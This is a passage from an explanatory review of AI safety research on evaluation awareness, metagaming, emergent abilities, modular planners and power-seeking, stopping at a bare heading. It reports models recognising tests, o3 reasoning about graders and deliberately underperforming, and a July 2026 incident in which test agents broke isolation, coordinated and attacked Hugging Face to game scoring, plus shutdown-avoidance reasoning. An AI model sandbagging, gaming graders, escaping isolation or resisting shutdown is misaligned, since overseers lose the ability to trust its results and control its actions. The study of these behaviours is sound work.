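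Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for traces of this knowledge in Olmo 3, a family of models that outsiders can examine at several stages of training. A probe could already separate benchmark questions from ordinary conversations in versions that had only been pretrained. The separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning and then changed little. So some of the information needed to recognise a test is present before fine-tuning, although a network can represent this difference without representing that it is itself being tested.

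### Using a fact that isn't in the prompt

A model may have read about a safety test during training, but the test prompt doesn't normally include that information. To use it, the model needs out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing on facts or patterns in the training data that don't appear in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues tested this with seven invented chatbots. They trained models on descriptions of the chatbots, for example that one called Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. They then named Pangolin in a prompt, asked a question in English, and checked whether the model answered in German. Other chatbots' tasks included answering incorrectly and giving a country's telephone code. The models couldn't write out any reasoning before answering.

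The models failed when each description appeared in only one form. After training on 300 copies of every description, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights answered at most 6 per cent of the questions correctly, up from 2 per cent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the marking. When they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy rose to 17 per cent. Real training data is more like the paraphrases, since the web repeats important facts in many different words. Larger models did better. Even the smallest could learn to repeat a description when asked, so their main difficulty was acting on what they had learned.

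In a harder version, the prompt named only the chatbot's maker. One set of training documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. The best model got only 9 per cent right overall. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the German questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts.

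Berglund and colleagues also examined what happens when out-of-context reasoning meets reinforcement learning. They asked a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews as Pangolin and rewarded it by this formula:

reward = positivity of the review (from 0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

Models were unlikely to find the bonus by trial and error, because the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Those that had read nothing about Pangolin learned to write glowing reviews in English, and their reward levelled off at 0.94. Reading the descriptions led the other models to the bonus. After 500 training steps they were writing in German 88 per cent of the time, and their average reward reached 9.16. The reward turned this into a general habit, and they later tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

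This is a toy example, but real models could go through the same two steps. A model might read that graders prefer long answers, write one for that reason, and receive a reward that makes the behaviour permanent.

In all these experiments, the prompt identified the chatbot in some way. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to testing self-locating knowledge. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then inserted examples of one chatbot's replies into a conversation as if GPT-4o had written them. When they then asked GPT-4o for its name, replies in German made it more likely to say Pangolin, the name of the German-speaking chatbot. But it mostly failed to identify the other two. Seeing replies from the one that favours words beginning with a vowel made GPT-4o less likely to give the right name. So models can sometimes infer who they are from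 what they appear to have done, but in 2025 they did so unreliably even in simple cases.

### Working out a city from distances

One way a model could acquire an unintended property, according to Carlsmith, is by inferring a strategically important fact from information that looked harmless. In the chatbot experiments, the training data stated each fact outright. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, instead tested whether a model could learn a fact that no training document stated.

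The researchers gave Paris the label "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave its distance or direction from some other city, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. A single distance only places the city somewhere on a circle. A second usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third can rule one out. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances, so the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

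They did the same with São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using about 5,000 documents per city, and repeated the training on ten copies of the model. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, they assigned an average probability of 57 per cent to the right one. The models did all this without writing out any reasoning.

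A model could have remembered the distances and worked out the city only when asked. To check how plausible this was, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. That model essentially failed to identify the cities, so they concluded that the trained models had probably worked out the answer during training.

Another task required the models to combine many more documents. Each document recorded one flip of a biased coin, and the models had to tell whether it landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated that telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave the wrong answer, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave "80 per cent" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin did. From these probabilities alone,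 the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

The models could state simple mathematical functions after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they did much worse with complex ones. When the data mixed two unnamed functions, they did only a little better than chance. Performance also varied between training runs and with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues therefore thought models in 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

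The experiment with the cities shows that a network can make this kind of inference internally during training. The inference was easier because the data contained only clues and the model had a label to attach its conclusion to. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to match a new label to a familiar place. A strategic fact might be harder to infer. If maintenance records implied that nobody watches a particular computer centre on Sundays, the model would have to work out something that no text had described.

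An agent that finds those records while doing its job has an easier task, because it can read them together and write out its reasoning. Many strategically important inferences could therefore take place during use, long after developers have chosen the training data. (This also complicates attempts to keep strategic knowledge out of a model by filtering that data.)

### Training that teaches a model what it is

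Developers intentionally give models some situational awareness. A chatbot that doesn't know it is a program may offer to phone a restaurant or claim to have eaten there. Berglund and colleagues point out that, after pretraining, developers reward models for accurate statements about themselves. They are unsure how much new knowledge this adds, because it uses far less data than pretraining. They also suggest that awareness gained at this stage may be easier to control.

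A little data may be enough for a model to understand its own situation if it mainly lacks the connection between itself and what it has read. When developers teach a model that it is an AI system made by a certain company, everything it learned in pretraining about that company and its tests becomes relevant to its own situation. Developers may therefore complete the model's understanding without intending to, by teaching it something useful and harmless.

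The results for Olmo 3 fit this explanation but don't prove it. Heidari and colleagues had another language model check answers for any hint that Olmo thought it was being tested. Such hints appeared in 0.9 per cent of the larger Olmo model's answers after pretraining, 3.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning version. Nearly all the hints in the later versions were weak or ambiguous.

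### Rewards for thinking about the scoring

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's habit of thinking about how its task is scored. Suppose a programming model considers what hidden tests might check in 2 per cent of its attempts, and passes 60 per cent of the time when it does and 50 per cent when it doesn't. It will then have considered the tests in 2.4 per cent of its successful attempts. If each round of training made the model behave as it did in its successful attempts, the odds of its considering the tests would grow by a fifth every round. After 14 rounds, it would consider them in about 21 per cent of attempts.

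Real training is less tidy, but OpenAI has observed a rise of roughly this kind. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported results from an experimental run that was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) later examined the run in more detail in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The run used reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during the run.

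The training run didn't include alignment tests, so o3 hadn't learned to recognise them by practising on them. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, so o3 wasn't just making the same remark everywhere. These results are much more direct evidence for Carlsmith's claim about byproducts than the experiments with invented chatbots, because they come from training a commercial model for an unrelated purpose.

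Schoen and Nitishinskaya place this awareness within a broader category they call metagaming. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge their character wouldn't have. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the situation described in the prompt. For example, o3 sometimes reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch a shortcut in its code. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, a test or ordinary use.

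Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capability. Longer reasoning can't fully explain this, because in one task metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives made a difference in another task, where the prompt said that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above a certain threshold. Reasoning about evaluation increased over the run under this rule, but not when the researchers reversed it so that a low score would prevent deployment.

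Much of this reasoning was confused. The model often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably. It could recognise an alignment test and still be wrong about which behaviour the testers wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found metagaming in a small share of real use, including about 0.03 per cent of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model showed no awareness that it was in real use in any of the cases they confirmed. It seems to have learned a habit of thinking about graders that helped during training, rather than an accurate picture of where it was.

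### Clues in the prompt

A model has to recognise its present circumstances from its input. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) investigated which clues small models use to do this. They gave prompts from tests and from real conversations to six models with between 1 billion and about 14 billion parameters, then asked the models to tell the two kinds apart and explain their answers.

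In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, more than 90 per cent of the explanations were about format, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as an invented website. For models near 12 billion weights, the share fell to about 60 per cent. In about another 35 per cent, the model mentioned a benchmark it remembered or reasoned about what the prompt was for.

Written explanations can differ from the computation that produced an answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The most influential 5 per cent of tokens accounted for about 70 per cent of the total estimated contribution in the smaller model and about 45 per cent in the larger one, which suggests that the larger model relied on more of the prompt. However, the researchers had asked all the models whether they were looking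 at a test, and a model that can answer this question well may never raise it unprompted.

### How researchers measure awareness

Many of these studies use the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Some of its questions test a model's knowledge of its own abilities, such as whether it could persuade someone better with thoughtful messages or with charm and beauty. In others, the model must recognise its own writing or judge whether a text comes from a test or from ordinary use. The part that researchers often use to study evaluation awareness has 400 items, half from tests and half from ordinary use.

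Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, adapted some of these questions for a larger benchmark with 14,381 items. The 18 models they tested scored between 45.8 and 66.1 out of 100, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. This total is a poor guide to whether a model understands its own situation, because it combines abilities as different as following social customs and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Of the four abilities in the situational awareness section, only stage judgement involves recognising whether the model is in training, testing or use. The others include planning how to move blocks and inferring causes from a passage of text.

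Li and colleagues also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people. They report the median model beating the human groups on only one ability, stage judgement. This may mean little, since few people have had to judge which stage of an AI system's life a prompt belongs to. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the scores may not describe the much more capable models of late 2026.

A benchmark uses direct questions, but developers mostly want to know whether a model recognises tests without being asked. Heidari and colleagues compared two ways of measuring this in six open models. A probe measured how test-like a prompt appeared in the model's activations, and a second language model judged whether the answer revealed any awareness of a test. The two measures barely agreed, with a correlation of at most 0.19 in any model or layer (1 would be perfect agreement). Yet pushing the activations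 towards the "test" side made three of the four models they tried this on more likely to mention being tested. The internal signal can therefore influence whether a model mentions a test, but it is a poor predictor of when the model will do so.

In the six open models, at least 93.9 per cent of the answers showed no sign of awareness. The problem appears to be more serious in leading commercial models. Heidari and colleagues cite reports of evaluation awareness from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In one case they cite, which Anthropic reported in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model's frequent statements that it was in a test had led the evaluator to consider its own results unreliable. The evaluator could no longer rule out that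 the model would have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real, though the statements don't show that it would have.

### Whether awareness grows with size

Developers could forecast evaluation awareness if it grew predictably with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that it does. For each layer of each model, they built a probe by subtracting the average activation on prompts about ordinary use from the average activation on prompts about tests. They then measured how well each probe separated the two kinds of prompt in SAD.

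Their measure, called AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen test item a higher score than a randomly chosen item from ordinary use. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Chaudhary and colleagues took the best layer in each model and plotted the distance between its AUROC and 0.5 against the number of weights. They concluded that the results followed a power law:

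distance from 0.5 = constant × (number of weights)^(another constant)

The paper gives a total of 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights, but names only ten models in those families. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not fit the pattern, because of concerns that they had seen benchmark questions in training. The largest Gemma model was also an outlier. The distance cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law of this form cannot continue indefinitely. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives the best layer more chances to score well by luck.

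Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested the claim on more sizes of Qwen and two other model families, using a similar method and the same part of SAD. Manek also asked each model directly whether an item came from a test or from ordinary use, a question that guessing would answer correctly half the time.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
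|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

In Qwen, the probe results rise and fall with no clear trend. In Gemma, both measures get worse as the model grows. The strongest internal signal is in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but when asked, that model did no better than chance and gave a usable answer only 60 per cent of the time. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the SAD questions and found no sign that they had, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

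These results count strongly against a universal law, at least for what such probes measure. They don't show that evaluation awareness stays flat in much larger models, because none of the models tested had more than 32 billion weights. The growth in o3 also happened during training, when a model's number of weights normally stays the same, so how developers train a model may matter more than its size.

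The location of the signal changed more consistently. In the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the best probe was 97 per cent of the way through the network, but in the two largest Qwen models it was among the first few layers. Gemma showed a similar but smaller shift. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the context more abstractly and do so in earlier layers. But a model has done very little computation by the first few layers, so a probe that works there may instead be responding mainly to vocabulary or layout.

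### From recognising a test to strategic awareness

Probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes an evaluation may instead detect the prompt's format, because benchmark questions usually look different from messages that people send to a chatbot. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and warned that their accuracy may reflect the layout of the prompt, leading people to overestimate the model's situational awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that probes can still detect context, such as whether a prompt comes from a test or ordinary use, if researchers train them on examples where format and context vary separately.

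A probe that separates tests from conversations is weak evidence that a model understands its situation. o3 gave better evidence when it sometimes wrote that hidden tests might catch a shortcut and then searched for the grader. It was connecting a fact about tests to its own actions, which the amnesiac actor failed to do.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. At the first, a system can identify itself as an AI. At the second, it can tell a test from ordinary use, and at the third, it understands its own training. At the fourth, which the paper calls "strategic awareness", it can reason about how its outputs will affect its future existence, modification or deployment. At the fifth, it can predict its own behaviour. Citing work from 2024, the paper says leading models have reached the first level and show an emerging form of the second.

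Models don't have to reach these levels in order. OpenAI's o3 reasoned at length about graders and rewards, yet it could give the wrong answer when a SAD question asked whether developers were using that question to oversee it. The paper's fourth level is also narrower than Carlsmith's concept of strategic awareness, which covers power over people and the environment in general. Recognising a multiple-choice test barely helps a model answer his two test questions, which are about having more computing power and resisting being switched off.

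The task in which a high score would prevent deployment comes closer to showing strategic awareness. The version of o3 that OpenAI released gave deliberately poor answers in 10.8 per cent of samples, compared with 1.7 per cent at the end of the earlier run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for the model's deployment or capabilities were at least part of the reason. If so, the model represented the consequences of a high score and chose its answers accordingly. But the task materials had stated that a high score would prevent deployment, whereas a system with strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense could infer this from ordinary information, such as a calendar entry for a meeting about whether to replace the model.

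## Emergence from scale and from combined parts

People call a property of an AI system emergent for at least four reasons: nobody aimed for it, nobody predicted it, it appeared suddenly as models grew, or the whole system has it but none of its parts do. The byproducts Carlsmith describes are emergent because nobody aimed for them. Evidence that a property appeared suddenly, or that a group outperforms its members, doesn't show that nobody aimed for the property.

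Everyday cases show that one of these meanings can apply without the others. A car engine gradually heats the bonnet, an effect designers expect but don't want. A fuse wire melts suddenly once the current passes a certain strength, as its maker intended. A deposit box with two locks opens only when both keys are used, which is also by design. An athlete may end the season faster than anyone predicted, even though the training was meant to increase speed.

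Researchers sometimes conflate these meanings. In an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the computer scientist Rylan Schaeffer said that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. But his research was about how scores change with a model's size, which is a separate question.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

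*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores alone would not have predicted it. The paper gives dozens of examples. In a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

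Planning often requires reasoning in several steps. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer helped only in models with about 100 billion weights or more. A low score can also be misleading. Even with 175 billion weights, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion weights without the changes they had proposed.

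These abilities were unintended only in the sense that pretraining did not explicitly include the tasks. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way. They did not think an ability always emerges at the same scale. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because it had better training data.

### A task with ten steps

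Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Many tests give no credit for a partly right answer, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others. Then:

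chance of completing the task = *p*¹⁰

The table shows three models of increasing size. The loss is −ln *p*, as in pretraining.

| Model | Loss per step | Success per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.36 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| Medium | 0.11 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| Large | 0.03 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 74% |

The loss falls by about the same factor each time, as a typical scaling law predicts when each model is larger than the last by a fixed multiple. The average number of correct steps also rises gradually. To someone who looked only at completed tasks, however, the ability would seem to appear suddenly. An even smaller model that got 30 per cent of the steps right would complete about six tasks in a million.

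Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. If a model gives the right option a probability of 49 per cent and the wrong one 51 per cent, it scores nothing, but a tiny improvement that puts the right option ahead earns it full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth improvement. When they still scored whole answers but added many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, even though BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. In LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced multiple-choice marks with a score based on the probabilities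 the model gave each option.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. In six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they could not predict from this at what model size the score would rise.

### Why a harsh metric can be the right one

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues argue that abilities look less unpredictable when the metric is continuous, not that researchers should stop using harsh metrics. All-or-nothing scoring is accurate for many plans. Nine correct digits out of ten do not open a safe. If a plan works only when every step does, its chance of success really does rise from 3 to 74 per cent in the example, even though nothing sudden happened inside the models.

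The same arithmetic suggests that an agent could also improve quickly by learning to retry failed steps. Suppose the small model learns to notice when a step has failed, and can try it once more because the failed attempt did no damage. Its chance of getting a step right rises from 0.7 to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and its chance of completing the task rises from 3 to 39 per cent. A developer who measured only first attempts would miss the change, because the model is no better at any single attempt.

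Real steps are rarely independent. An early mistake may ruin everything after it, or the agent may find a way around a step it can't do. So the formula doesn't predict well how any particular agent will perform, but it explains why small gains in reliability can matter so much for long plans.

### Jumps that remain

The choice of metric does not explain every jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two large multiple-choice tests using continuous scores as well as accuracy. All the measures began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and the paper concludes that continuous metrics cannot remove this tipping point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, also show sharp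 jumps under metrics that give partial credit.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside the training process. The researchers studied small Pythia language models with between 14 million and 410 million weights. They had ten versions of each size, which started from different random weights, and copies of each version saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated list of numbers. The researchers avoided a harsh metric by tracking the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

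In the training runs shown, that probability stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. These copies were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied from version to version. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten versions of the models with 160 million and 410 million weights did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

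The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads. The heads that later mattered had spread their attention almost evenly over the text, but after the jump some attended to the previous token and others to the place in the list to copy from. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the model from just before it. This recovered much of the missing performance, so learning where to attend seems to have been the main obstacle.

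This is compatible with the smooth fall in overall loss, because the loss averages over an enormous number of predictions, and thousands of small skills that arrive at different times can add up to a smooth curve. But the models were very small, the tasks were very simple, and the researchers measured emergence on single examples, so the results don't establish that planning arrives in one step. The planning features in smaller Qwen-3 models suggest that it develops more gradually.

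The dispute has narrowed, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Harsh metrics probably explain many of the original examples, but some skills appear abruptly even when researchers measure the underlying probabilities.

### Whether precursors could give warning

If a dangerous ability depends on many steps, developers can look for the steps before the whole sequence works. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete about one task in 1,000, so a test with 100 tasks will record no successes about 91 per cent of the time. If the same test scored each step separately, it would easily detect an improvement from 50 to 70 per cent per step, long before the model could complete the task reliably.

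The probability of the right token is less useful for predicting a skill like copying a list, because it barely moves before the skill suddenly improves. Imposing the attention patterns that a model learns later in training brings the skill out early, but developers can't obtain those patterns until a model has learned them. A more practical approach would be to train several small models from different starting weights. If two out of ten acquire a skill, a larger model is more likely to acquire it, even if the other eight show no sign of it. Developers could also use the pretraining loss at which an ability appears in one model to forecast when it will appear in others, but they have to observe the ability in that first model before they can do this.

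All these methods require developers to know what to look for. Wei and colleagues thought we probably don't know all the tasks language models can perform. To look for planning, developers could test separately whether a model can predict the effects of an action, compare two options and recover from an error. Good results on all three would be a reason to test for planning more thoroughly, but would not show that the model combines these abilities when nobody asks it to.

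### An executive made of modules

Agency might also come from combining systems instead of enlarging one. In Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, separate modules write plans, forecast earnings, predict whether human judges would approve, and assign the work.

Suppose the company sets a rule that the system should carry out the plan with the highest forecast among those with at least a 90 per cent chance of satisfying the judges. The modules assess three plans:

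| Plan | Forecast gain | Chance that judges approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | $2 million | 99% |
| Open a second factory | $5 million | 95% |
| Bribe a safety inspector | $9 million | 3% |

The system opens the factory. If the city refuses planning permission, the forecast for that plan falls and the system cuts prices instead, which is the flexible behaviour we expect from a planner. The goal of raising earnings within the law comes from the rule that connects the modules. The forecasting module would make the same forecasts if the company wanted to lose money, and the other module only predicts the judges' verdict.

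The company designed this planning, but the same kind could arise without anyone setting out to complete the loop. Suppose different departments buy the drafting, forecasting and legal tools, and managers read the results and decide what to do. To save time, someone writes a script that sends each draft back for revision until its forecast stops improving. A year later, someone else connects the approved drafts to the system that assigns work. Each change is a small convenience, but together they produce a system that proposes actions, predicts their results, uses those predictions to choose, and acts.

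Carlsmith gives a reason to expect changes like these. People can do some of the subtasks in a modular system, including oversight, but they hold the system back more as its other parts get faster, so there will be pressure to automate their share. He adds that keeping a person in the system may make no difference if their work doesn't meaningfully constrain it. For example, a manager who approves 200 plans a day without reading them does little to constrain what the system does.

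Connected modules can become a planner by accident only if they form a loop in which predictions determine what the system does next. A chain that translates a report, summarises it and emails the summary to the board may behave in surprising ways, but nothing in it chooses actions by their predicted effects. Engineers may well recognise a planning loop when they see all of it, but probably not if each of them sees only one connection.

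The company could also build a planner deliberately but end up with one that pursues an unintended goal. Suppose the drafting module writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are illegal, and the legal module catches 98 per cent of the illegal ones, leaving two. If illegal plans tend to earn more, one of those two may well have the highest forecast profit, and the system will carry it out. Every module has worked fairly well, but the combined system selects for profitable plans that the legal module passes, even if they are illegal.

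### Measuring what a group adds

People often say that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts without saying how anyone could check. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose an exact criterion. They divide the information that two parts give about an outcome into four amounts:

total information = shared information + information only in A + information only in B + synergy

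Synergy is information available only from the parts together. Suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the chance that the lamp is lit at 50 per cent, but knowing both shows whether it is lit, so all the information is synergy. Two thermometers in the same room would instead give mostly shared information. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergy about outcomes that matter to the task.

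They say that this criterion, unlike emergence with scale, doesn't depend on how researchers score performance. It does depend on which rule researchers add to calculate one of the four amounts, because ordinary information theory gives only three equations for them. Several rules exist, and Riedl and Rosas accept that none is best for every purpose. The lamp also shows that a system can have synergy without anything close to agency.

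A single network is also made of parts that work together. Riedl and Rosas describe research finding that attention heads in the middle layers of language models have more synergy, while those in the early and late layers mostly carry the same information. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, and disabling the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling the others. This suggests that training can produce processing that no single part does alone, even if nobody designed it. However, the researchers measured only pairs of heads and did not test for planning.

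*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

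The game is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 50 and the guesses add up to 45, ten agents that each add 1 will bring the total to 55. If they then all subtract 1, the total returns to 45, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. If five agents keep their guesses while the other five add 1, the total is 50 and the group wins.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The agents received only the rules, or also a persona with an occupation and personality, or a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his measures was:

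score = information in the group's current error about its next error − sum of the information in each agent's current guess about that next error

A positive score means that the state of the group predicts its future better than the agents' separate guesses added together. The typical score was above zero in all three conditions, but only about 3.5 per cent of the individual groups were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a share that chance alone could produce. The evidence therefore rests on the pooled results, which suggest a general tendency more than a set of strongly coordinated groups.

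The agents coordinated stably only when they were told to think about the others. In that condition, but not in the other two conditions, the guesses of any three agents typically helped to predict the group's next error. The groups still did not win significantly more often. A small Llama model with 8 billion weights largely failed to escape the cycle of guessing too high and too low. Riedl tested only one game, and he warns that synergy also arises in very simple systems and is not a sign of sophisticated thought.

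A single instruction made the agents more coordinated, even though they had no way to communicate. A developer might include a similar instruction to make agents more considerate or efficient, and unintentionally make them more coordinated as well.

### The incident of July 2026

A much larger case of coordination took place when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had investigators at OpenAI's offices for six days and described the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

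OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked.

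The agents developed an organisation that nobody had given them. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed on parts of the work. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents also adopted conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop.

METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. One reason was that some agents risked their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. This conclusion is an informal judgement, not a measurement of synergy. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not include all the messages. But the main facts don't depend on fine distinctions, and the coordination was plainly unintended.

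OpenAI had given each agent a goal and the means to pursue it over many steps, and the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, so agency did not arise here from systems that lacked it. Many also had the same problem to solve, which gave them an obvious reason to cooperate. Cutting off their communication would still have left hundreds of separate planners, whereas disconnecting the modules of Carlsmith's automated executive would leave a forecaster, a writer of plans and a predictor of legal opinions, none of them trying to run a company.

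The incident does show that tests of single agents can miss what a group will do. It also makes unplanned organisation among AI systems seem much more plausible than it did in 2021. But to show that non-agents can combine into an agent by accident, researchers would need to find an agentic system whose components don't plan when run alone.

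## Why planning and awareness together could lead to power-seeking

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had tests to pass, and nobody had asked them to break into another company. METR thinks they did it mainly to find out how the scoring worked, which would have helped them pass almost any test. Instrumental convergence is the more general thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation. If it is true, we can predict some of what a capable planner will do without knowing its final goals.

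*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is an early statement of the thesis. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing, unless someone explicitly counteracted these "drives". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the thesis its usual form. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper also argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together, Bostrom's two claims suggest that an AI system with an odd but harmless-sounding goal might still compete with people for resources.

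### What each property contributes

Suppose a company wants an AI system to finish a report by morning, and an operator intends to switch off its server at midnight. If the system writes each word only because that word is likely to come next, it isn't choosing words for their consequences. It may have learned that a computer can't finish a report without electricity, but it doesn't use that fact to decide what to do. A planner that models only the text of the report can compare outlines and choose the best, but it can't work out that staying on would help, because its model doesn't include the server or the operator.

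A system with both planning and strategic awareness can predict that the report will be unfinished at midnight and compare ways to avoid this, such as writing faster or asking the operator to wait. Asking is a harmless way to keep a little power, but the same reasoning could favour an option the operator would not accept. This won't necessarily happen, because the system's search may never include such options, or its other motives may outweigh the reasons for choosing them.

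Planning and strategic awareness matter because they could lead a system to seek kinds of power that nobody trained it to seek. Some power-seeking requires neither. For example, a network rewarded for collecting gold in a game may keep collecting it because training reinforced this behavior, without predicting what the gold could buy. But we would not expect the same training to make the network accumulate money in a bank account.

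### Four rooms and two doors

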